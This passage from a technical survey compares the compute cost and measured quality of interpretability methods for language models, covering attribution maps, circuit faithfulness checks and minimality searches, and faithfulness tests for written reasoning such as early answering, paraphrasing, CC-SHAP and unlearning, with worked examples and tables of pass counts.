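| 2,000 tokens, 100 units | 120 | 1,390 | 300,000 | 2.2 million |
| 4,000 tokens, 200 units | 220 | 4,780 | 990,000 | 13.2 million |
| 4,000 tokens, merged into 100 units | 120 | 1,390 | 540,000 | 3.8 million |

Merging cuts the tokens for the longer response by more than two-thirds, with the same loss of detail as any use of longer units.

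Wei and colleagues also cut one dataset to 1,400 questions because of the check, leaving 3,981 questions across five datasets, each answered by four models. If every response were like the running example, an H100 at peak speed would take about a day to compute AttriCoT's scores and about a week to check them. Checking each competing method would take another week, because each ranks the units differently. On the school mathematics problems, they compared up to 12 methods.

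### Checking a circuit

A circuit needs far fewer runs because the researcher can test all its parts at once. Activation patching feeds the altered prompt's activations through every connection outside the circuit. If the circuit carries out the behaviour, the target should hardly change. The patched run takes one pass per prompt and circuit size, however many components the model has. Its extra arithmetic grows with the number of connections in the circuit, because the program can start from each component's saved input and correct only for those connections. For a circuit with 1% of the example's 1.59 million connections, this adds less than 1% to the pass.

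The check's share of the total computation depends on how the researcher found the circuit. In the running example, edge attribution patching with 120 prompt pairs takes the equivalent of about 456 forward passes, and checking circuits of ten different sizes takes 1,200 more. ACDC takes up to 1.59 million passes for a single pair, so the check is negligible by comparison.

Errors in individual estimates also matter less when the selected circuit is checked. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the gradient estimates for connections explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Estimates this poor can still pick out a useful set of connections, and running the circuit tests that set directly, without patching each connection.

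### How the score depends on the ablation

Researchers disagree about which activations should replace those of the components outside the circuit. Mean ablation uses each component's average activation over a set of other prompts, while resample ablation uses its activation on one prompt drawn from that set. Researchers can also ablate whole components or only the connections between them.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares these choices on a published circuit for the names task. Resample ablation gave lower faithfulness scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Mean ablation scores rose with the number of prompts averaged. The version of the circuit that best matched the original researchers' hypothesis, with specific connections at specific token positions, had a median score well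 over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit performs the task more strongly than the whole model, so it matches the model poorly.

These results make it hard to compare circuits from different studies, and a researcher who uses a different ablation may discover a different circuit. Computing time is a weak reason to report only one version of the test. Using both ablations on both components and connections would take four runs per prompt and circuit size, so the 1,200 runs above would become 4,800. For the running example, those would take about three and a half minutes on an H100 at peak speed.

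### Comparing with random circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared published circuits with random ones. A circuit passes their sufficiency test (different from the highlight measure of the same name) if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size, at 95% confidence. They drew 100 random circuits, so a candidate has to beat at least 96 of them. In a second test, they removed the candidate from the model and compared the damage with that from removing random circuits.

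The minimality test looks for connections that the circuit doesn't need. It adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new connections and records how much the score changes. Repeating this shows how much the score typically changes when an irrelevant connection is removed. If removing one of the circuit's own connections changes the score no more than that, the connection is probably unnecessary. The test used 10,000 random connections for each of the two circuits in GPT-2 small, and each connection takes two runs per prompt, one with it and one without.

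The table applies these checks to the running example with 120 prompts. It omits runs on the unablated model and runs that remove the circuit's own connections.

| Check | Runs per prompt | Shortest possible time on an H100, 120 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One circuit | 1 | 5 seconds |
| Ten circuit sizes | 10 | 53 seconds |
| Ten circuit sizes, four kinds of ablation | 40 | 3.5 minutes |
| 100 random circuits | 100 | 9 minutes |
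| Removing each of 100 random circuits | 100 | 9 minutes |
| 10,000 random connections for the minimality test | 20,000 | 29 hours |

Shi and colleagues also used two stricter tests that need few runs. One checks whether the circuit outperforms the model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit. The other checks whether the model's performance without the circuit is statistically independent of its original performance. This second test repeatedly shuffles scores the researcher already has, so the repetitions need no further model runs.

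Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all the strict tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models passed the equal-performance test, and the two in GPT-2 small also failed the independence and minimality tests. Those two were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the names circuit, and about half from a circuit for comparing years, with little change in faithfulness. A single faithfulness score would not have shown that the second circuit was about twice as large as necessary.

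The removal test was unreliable for the same two circuits. When Shi and colleagues used activations from an altered prompt, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen when they set activations to zero. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Proving that a circuit is minimal

Showing that a circuit works takes one run per prompt, but showing that no smaller circuit works can take an impossible number. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out four increasingly strict meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy model. Here is a version with the parts relabelled. The model receives two bits, x and y, and has six components:

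- A outputs y.
- B and C each output x.
- D and E each output 1 if x and y differ, and 0 otherwise.
- F always outputs 0.

The model's output is 1 if an odd number of components output 1. Two components with the same output cancel, so B cancels C, D cancels E, and the model's output always equals y.

In the weakest sense, a circuit is minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. The full set of six qualifies because the model needs A, even though F does nothing. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. A, B and C together meet this condition, but removing both B and C leaves A, which gives the right output alone. A circuit is subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it. B and D together qualify because their combined output is y and neither works alone. In the strictest sense, a circuit is minimal if no faithful circuit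 in the model has fewer components, and only A qualifies.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) introduced the weakest meaning of "minimal" and a fast search for circuits that meet it. The search puts the components in order and removes the first half. If the rest is still faithful, it removes half of what remains. Otherwise, it restores half of what it removed. For n components, this takes about log₂(n) checks.

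A greedy sweep instead tries each component once and leaves out those that the circuit can do without. It takes n checks but guarantees only the weakest kind of minimality, since a component that was necessary early in the sweep may become unnecessary after later removals. To guarantee a locally minimal circuit, Hadad and colleagues repeat the sweep until it removes nothing, which takes up to about n²/2 checks. For one prompt in the running example:

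| Search | Guarantee | Checks, 1,024 heads | Checks, 1.59 million connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | Some component is necessary | 10 | 21 |
| One sweep | Some component is necessary | 1,024 | 1.59 million |
| Repeated sweeps, worst case | Every component is necessary | 524,800 | 1.3 × 10¹² |

At one forward pass per check, the last figure would take about 1,750 years of H100 time.

The two stricter meanings take more tests to check by direct search. A circuit of 20 components has about a million subsets to rule out. Proving that no circuit of five heads works in the running example would require testing 9 × 10¹² combinations.

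If adding components to a faithful circuit never made it unfaithful, a single sweep would guarantee a subset-minimal circuit, because a component that was necessary once would stay necessary as others were removed. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that real circuits can lack it. As they removed connections from the names circuit, its faithfulness went up as well as down, partly because some heads lower the model's preference for the right answer.

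Hadad and colleagues' checks also take much more compute than a forward pass. They use verification software to prove that a circuit agrees with the model across a continuous range of inputs, including ones nobody sampled, but have demonstrated this only on vision models. Circuits found by standard methods broke under small changes to the input.

There are theoretical limits to how much a faster algorithm can help. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, argue that understanding circuits is computationally hard even without the practical obstacles, and prove that the task can't be approximated efficiently either. These results apply to algorithms that must work for every possible network. A heuristic may still find small, faithful circuits in a particular language model, but the researcher can't be sure that a smaller one doesn't exist.

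### Sampling or skipping the check

A researcher who only wants to know how good an attribution method is on average can check a sample. Drawing curves for 10 randomly chosen sentences out of the example's 100 response sentences would take about 139 passes instead of 1,390, which is close to the compute needed for the scores. The researcher would learn little about the other 90 sentences, so sampling is a poor choice when someone will act on one particular explanation.

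Using fewer cut-offs also reduces the number of passes. The example's last response sentence has 23 cut-offs, and limiting every sentence to five would bring the total down to 500 passes or fewer. With only five, the researcher would know roughly how far the log-probability fell but not which removal caused the fall. AttriCoT already removed every unit separately, so its runs provide the first point of each curve.

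With Shi and colleagues' thresholds, a candidate circuit has to be compared with at least 29 random circuits to pass, and with exactly 29 it has to beat every one. Using only 29 would cut the nine minutes in the table to under three, but a good circuit could fail because one random circuit happened to beat it.

Even when a method's scores add up to an exact total, as DeltaTrace's do, the ranking still needs to be checked, because the scores would add up even if the method credited the wrong tokens.

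Checking an attribution against planted evidence needs no model runs beyond the attribution itself. It shows whether the method finds the evidence the model should use, which may differ from the evidence it did use. In Liang and colleagues' results, the choice of check affected which method scored better. When the model had to retrieve eight keys from a long prompt, DeltaTrace put 13.6% of the planted evidence in its top 10% of tokens and FlashTrace put 7.7%. But FlashTrace had the better deletion curve on the same task, with an area of 0.35 against DeltaTrace's 0.43.

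## Which kind of test is cheaper, and under what conditions?

Sun and colleagues timed six tests of written explanations on an Nvidia A100 processor. They averaged the times over three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Average time per example | Relative to early answering |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.042 seconds | 1 |
| Early answering | 0.043 seconds | 1 |
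| Adding mistakes | 3.88 seconds | 90 |
| Paraphrasing | 5.42 seconds | 126 |
| CC-SHAP | 5 minutes | 7,000 |
| Unlearning each step | 20 minutes | 28,000 |

The two fastest tests need no new text. Adding mistakes and paraphrasing both need new text and take about 100 times as long. CC-SHAP's masked reruns take 55 times as long as paraphrasing, and unlearning takes four times as long as CC-SHAP.

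The timings must exclude generating the original explanation, because a model of this size can't write a chain of reasoning in 0.043 seconds. They also cover only one application of each corruption. The unlearning time depends on the number of reasoning steps, which isn't reported with the timings. If the chains had about five steps, as in Tutek and colleagues' study, each step took about four minutes, and the running example's 100 steps would take nearly seven hours.

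The ratios also depend on the setup. Sun and colleagues used a helper model with 7 billion parameters. In Parcalabescu and Frank's experiments, CC-SHAP took only a third longer than paraphrasing (4 minutes versus 3), not 55 times as long.

These differences matter most in training, where Sun and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question. At the average times, scoring them takes under 2 seconds with early answering, more than 3 hours with CC-SHAP and more than 13 hours with unlearning. The researchers didn't train on CC-SHAP because it takes too much compute, but they did train on the unlearning test, which takes four times as long by their own timings. They don't explain why they treated the two tests differently.

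The unlearning test uses gradients only to train the model's weights. None of the six tests swaps activations or uses gradients to score influence, so a comparison with methods that do has to rely on counting passes.

### Passes for each method

The table below gives each method's computation for the running example, as a multiple of one forward pass over all 2,500 tokens. The other columns show the factor by which this total grows when one quantity doubles. Doubling the number of layers doubles the parameters, and doubling the width roughly quadruples them. The counts leave out helper models and the growth of attention's computation with text length. They include prefix caching only in the rows marked "cached".

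| Method | Full passes | Prompt doubles | Response doubles | Layers double | Width doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing a written explanation** | | | | | |
| Filler, once | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Early answering at every sentence, cached | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2 | 4 |
| Adding one mistake | 1 (1,000 tokens written) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Adding a mistake at every sentence, cached | 40 (all written) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
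| CC-SHAP | 1,200 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2 | 4 |
| Unlearning every sentence | 2,650 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Causal Faithfulness | 16,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4 | 4 |
| **Scoring the prompt** | | | | | |
| Gradient times input | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| DeltaTrace | 3.1 or more | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out, 20 sentences | 20 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 104 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
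| Leave-one-out, 500 tokens | 500 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| **Mapping influence between sentences** | | | | | |
| One gradient per response sentence | 109 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Removing each sentence (AttriCoT) | 120 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Resampling, 100 continuations per sentence, cached | 4,000 (all written) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Searching the network** | | | | | |
| Attribution patching | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
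| Edge attribution patching | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Attribution patching with both repairs | 21 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Patching every head | 1,024 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4 | 8 |
| Patching every connection | 1.59 million | 1.2 | 1.8 | 8 | 16 |
| Patching every head at every position | 2.56 million | 1.4 | 3.2 | 4 | 8 |

The filler row shows how the computation for a single pass grows. A method with a larger number in its row also needs more runs, or more work between runs. A longer prompt mainly affects methods that rerun the model for each prompt token or sentence, and a longer response mainly affects sentence maps. A deeper or wider network requires more runs only when a researcher searches the network.

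Counting passes measures the amount of arithmetic, so it understates the time taken by tests that require generating text. Depending on the batch size, generating the example's response takes between 4 and about 220 times as long as scoring it. Sun and colleagues measured a ratio of 90 between adding mistakes and early answering, which is within this range.

### Gradient estimate or exhaustive sweep

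Suppose a researcher wants the most important of N components. A sweep takes N patched runs. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of 3.1 forward passes, followed by K patched runs to verify the top of its list. The estimate therefore takes less computation when

N > K + 3.

Counting the two unpatched runs that the sweep also needs lowers the threshold to about K + 1. For 1,024 heads and 20 verifications, the estimate takes about 23 passes, a 44th as many as the sweep.

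K is the number of components the researcher verifies, which may be larger than the number wanted. Even with 400 verifications, using the estimate takes less than half the computation of the sweep over heads. It takes more than the sweep only if the researcher has to verify nearly every component.

The inequality doesn't account for accuracy, which matters most when N is small. With 32 whole layers and 10 verifications, the estimate takes 13 passes instead of 32 and saves less than a second. Gradients are also least reliable for components this large, so ordinary patching is the better choice. If a long prompt makes ordinary patching too slow, Kramár and colleagues recommend patching in fixed blocks for a single prompt pair and in random subsets for many pairs.

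The sweep compares better as the number of targets grows, because one patched run shows the effect on every target, while each gradient covers only one. With R targets and K verified heads in total, the gradient estimate takes about 2 + 1.08R + K passes. If the same 20 verified heads serve every target, the estimate takes less computation than a sweep over 1,024 heads for up to about 930 targets. If each target has a different 20 heads, the estimate takes less computation only for up to 48 targets.

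### Causes against targets

Testing how every cause affects every target takes one pass per cause with interventions and one pass per target with gradients. Interventions therefore take less compute when there are fewer causes than targets, and gradients take less when there are more.

| Causes | Targets | Interventions, in full passes | Gradients, in full passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prompt tokens | Whole response, summed | 500 | 2.1 |
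| 20 prompt sentences | 100 response sentences | 20 | 109 |
| 20 prompt and 100 response sentences | 100 response sentences | 120 | 109 |
| 2,500 tokens | 100 response sentences | 2,500 | 109 |
| 20 prompt sentences | 2,000 response tokens | 20 | 2,150 |

The researcher can lower either number, by grouping tokens into sentences or by summing the response, at the price of detail.

When gradient tests and intervention tests need similar amounts of compute, interventions are the better choice, because a researcher who wants to confirm gradients with removals will end up running most of the interventions anyway.

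### A single verdict

Editing the written reasoning takes the least computation if the tester only needs to know whether one answer depended on it. A filler test takes one forward pass. A gradient takes at least a forward and a backward pass. Comparing the causes of the answer with those of the explanation, as CC-SHAP does, requires two targets and so about 3.2 passes.

This advantage can disappear if the edited test needs new text. If the chip handles one response at a time, a hint test takes at least 9.6 seconds to write 2,000 tokens. The two-target gradient comparison would take about 0.14 seconds. These figures compare only computing time, because no study discussed so far has checked whether gradients could replace Shapley values in CC-SHAP.

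Tests that rely on a changed answer also waste most of their runs if few edits change it. At the 1.4% rate that Siegel and colleagues measured, a tester needs about 71 word insertions for each useful case. Generating a full response for each insertion, at the example's response length, would take about 11 minutes unbatched or 12 seconds in large batches. CC-SHAP takes at least 52 seconds and gives a score for every example. If the model answers before explaining, the tester can score the 71 answers first and generate only one explanation, which makes the insertions faster again.

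### Three worked cases

Suppose the model has already written one 2,000-token response, and a tester wants to know whether the reasoning mattered. Early answering at every sentence takes 1.8 passes, or 0.08 seconds at an H100's peak speed. If the answer without any reasoning differs from the original, the reasoning made a difference, so the tester can stop.

If the answer stays the same, the tester can run the unlearning test, which applies to exactly these cases. It would take 2,650 passes, or about two minutes at peak speed. If half the responses need this second test, the average is about 1,330 passes per response, nearly all of them for unlearning.

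**A sentence-to-sentence map.** Removing each sentence in turn takes 120 passes, or fewer than 60 with prefix caching.

Wei and colleagues found that the influence of one reasoning step on later steps falls quickly over the first few steps, then levels off into a long tail. A researcher could therefore reduce the computation further by scoring only the next ten sentences after each removed response sentence. The prompt sentences would still need full-length runs, because their relative influence often rises again in the middle or late part of the reasoning. The total would be about 25 passes. This shortcut would miss the long tail, and Wei and colleagues didn't test it.

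Checking the full map with a curve for every sentence takes 1,390 runs. Many stop early, so the total is equivalent to about 880 full passes, seven times the computation of the map itself. A researcher who plans to check every score has little reason to reduce the computation used for attribution. If only the final answer matters, one gradient replaces the map and takes 2.1 passes.

**A search over all heads.** The best method depends on the length and number of the prompts.

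| Search | Sweep, shortest time on an H100 | Estimate and 20 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of 15-token prompts | 0.3 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds |
| One pair, full example | 45 seconds | 1 second |
| 120 pairs, full example | 90 minutes | 2 minutes |
| One pair, every head at every position | 31 hours | 1 second |

For one short pair, the sweep is so fast that using an estimate would only add error. Kramár and colleagues likewise report that their method offers no benefit when patching large components on short texts. For the case in the bottom row, only the estimate is practical, though 20 verifications will probably be too few for 2.56 million components.

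The researcher can also choose how much to check. Kramár and colleagues suggest skipping the search for missed components if a few omissions don't matter. In some cases, a researcher who can also tolerate false alarms could skip the verification. The estimate alone takes 0.13 seconds per pair, or about 16 seconds for the 120 pairs.

### Access, memory and batching

Commercial model APIs usually return only text, sometimes with token probabilities. Through such an API, a tester can edit the prompt but can't compute gradients, swap activations or make the model unlearn a reasoning step.

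The remaining tests need fewer model calls when the tester has access to the model's probabilities. One call then shows how much an edit changed the probability of the answer. Without access, the tester has to estimate that probability by sampling answers repeatedly. Fifty samples still leave a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so a test that takes one call with probabilities takes 50 calls for a rough result without them.

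AttriCoT and CC-SHAP both need the probability of a fixed text after an altered input, so neither can run through an interface that gives probabilities only for newly generated tokens. Wei and colleagues call AttriCoT a black-box method and CC-SHAP a white-box one, but their definition counts log-probabilities as internal access, which would make AttriCoT a white-box method too.

Gradient computations run out of memory sooner than forward passes. Two H100s can hold Llama-3-70B's weights with about 20 gigabytes to spare, but a backward pass over the example's 2,500 tokens would need about 46 gigabytes for stored activations. The researcher needs a third GPU or has to recompute activations during the backward pass.

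Recomputing increases the compute needed for one gradient from about 2.1 passes to about 3. This hardly matters for the 5,120 heads of the larger model, but it does for a sentence map, where every target needs its own backward pass. If each backward pass requires another forward pass, 100 targets take about 210 passes instead of 109, and removing the 120 sentences becomes the better choice.

Forward passes also benefit more from batching, because more of them fit in memory at once. With the 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, 64 gigabytes remain after loading the weights. A full-length backward pass takes about 9 gigabytes, so only six or seven fit at once, compared with many more forward passes. This matters most for short prompts, which leave the processor largely idle unless it handles many together. Wei and colleagues made the sentence-masking method more efficient, without changing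 its result, by running all the altered texts in one batch instead of one call at a time.

The number of prompts rarely changes which method takes less compute, because the sweep, the estimate and the verification runs all grow in proportion to it. It does determine whether the difference is large enough to matter, since a saving of 44 seconds on one prompt pair becomes 88 minutes on 120 pairs.

### Do the more expensive tests measure better?

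Zaman and Srivastava built a benchmark from edited models, in which two versions of a model give the same answer for different reasons. It gives a partial answer to which kind of test takes less compute for written explanations. One of its four tasks is simple fact-checking.

The other three tasks use the same idea. In an analogy task, one version can rely on the fact that Paris is the capital of France, while the other can rely only on the fact that it is a French city. In a counting task, the edit turns a countertop into a fruit and a grape into furniture, so the number of fruits stays the same. In multi-step questions, Genghis Khan has either seven or eleven children, both more than Julius Caesar's three. In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by putting new facts in the prompt and supplied explanations that state the edited reason.

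Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which a test gives the faithful explanation a strictly higher score than the unfaithful one. A test that assigned random continuous scores would get about 0.5. The table below combines these results with Sun and colleagues' timings. The averages weight all combinations of task and model equally. The two studies used different sets of models.

| Test | Time per example | Average, four tasks and two models | Range | Average without analogies |
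|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.042 seconds | 0.49 | 0.27 to 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Early answering | 0.043 seconds | 0.46 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Adding mistakes | 3.88 seconds | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrasing | 5.42 seconds | 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP | 5 minutes | 0.56 | 0.32 to 0.94 | 0.54 |

CC-SHAP takes about 7,000 times as long as the filler test and scores 0.07 higher on average. Paraphrasing does about as well as CC-SHAP in 1/55 of the time, and its scores vary much less. Paraphrasing beat chance by a statistically reliable margin in five of the eight combinations, but no test did so on the multi-step questions. The filler test had the highest score on the fact-checking task, 0.82 with Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 0.28 with Gemma 2 9B.

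The last column matters because the analogy edits often failed. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to the edited model than the unfaithful one. It was for nearly all fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the model had learned the real capitals too well. CC-SHAP's extreme scores of 0.32 and 0.94 both come from the analogy task. Without that task, paraphrasing has the highest average.

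Two tests of explanations written after the answer scored close to zero. Word insertion scored 0.000 in every combination. These tests are pass-or-fail, and a pair of explanations with the same verdict counts as a failure, so random verdicts would score only 0.25. A score of zero means that word insertion never separated a pair in the right direction, not that it rated the unfaithful explanations higher.

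Which test is best also depends on whether the researchers edit the model's prompt or its weights. They reported a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of scores on the fact-checking task, but most of that agreement comes from the two tests that scored near zero. Among the other six tests, the correlation is about −0.4.

The tests ranked differently on explanations that the model wrote itself. With Qwen 2.5 7B, paraphrasing averaged 0.54 over the four tasks, early answering 0.53 and CC-SHAP 0.45. These explanations often failed to mention the edited fact in the analogy and counting tasks, which makes them a harder but less certain test.

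Using larger models didn't consistently improve the tests' scores. As the Qwen model grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the paraphrasing test's score rose from 0.74 to 0.94 on the counting task but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on analogies. Zaman and Srivastava left CC-SHAP out of these runs because it was too slow, so the benchmark can't show whether its extra computation gives better results on larger models.

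The benchmark also leaves out unlearning, the slowest of the six timed tests. Sun and colleagues found that training on the unlearning test improved scores on the other tests more consistently than training on those tests improved the unlearning score, and they recommend it as the more reliable training target. This evidence for unlearning is indirect, and the counts support it only weakly. Training on unlearning improved another test's score in 47 of 55 cases (85%), while training on the four text-corruption tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 (83%).

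The 55 cases leave out one setup, in which training on unlearning improved only one of the five other scores. Including it, scores improved in 48 of 60 cases, or 80%. A shared improvement also doesn't prove that either test measures faithfulness. Sun and colleagues say they measured how much the tests agree under training, not whether the tests are valid.

A fast test can't simply replace a slow one. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests and CC-SHAP on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. CC-SHAP agreed most with word insertion, which never told the two members of a pair apart in Zaman and Srivastava's benchmark.
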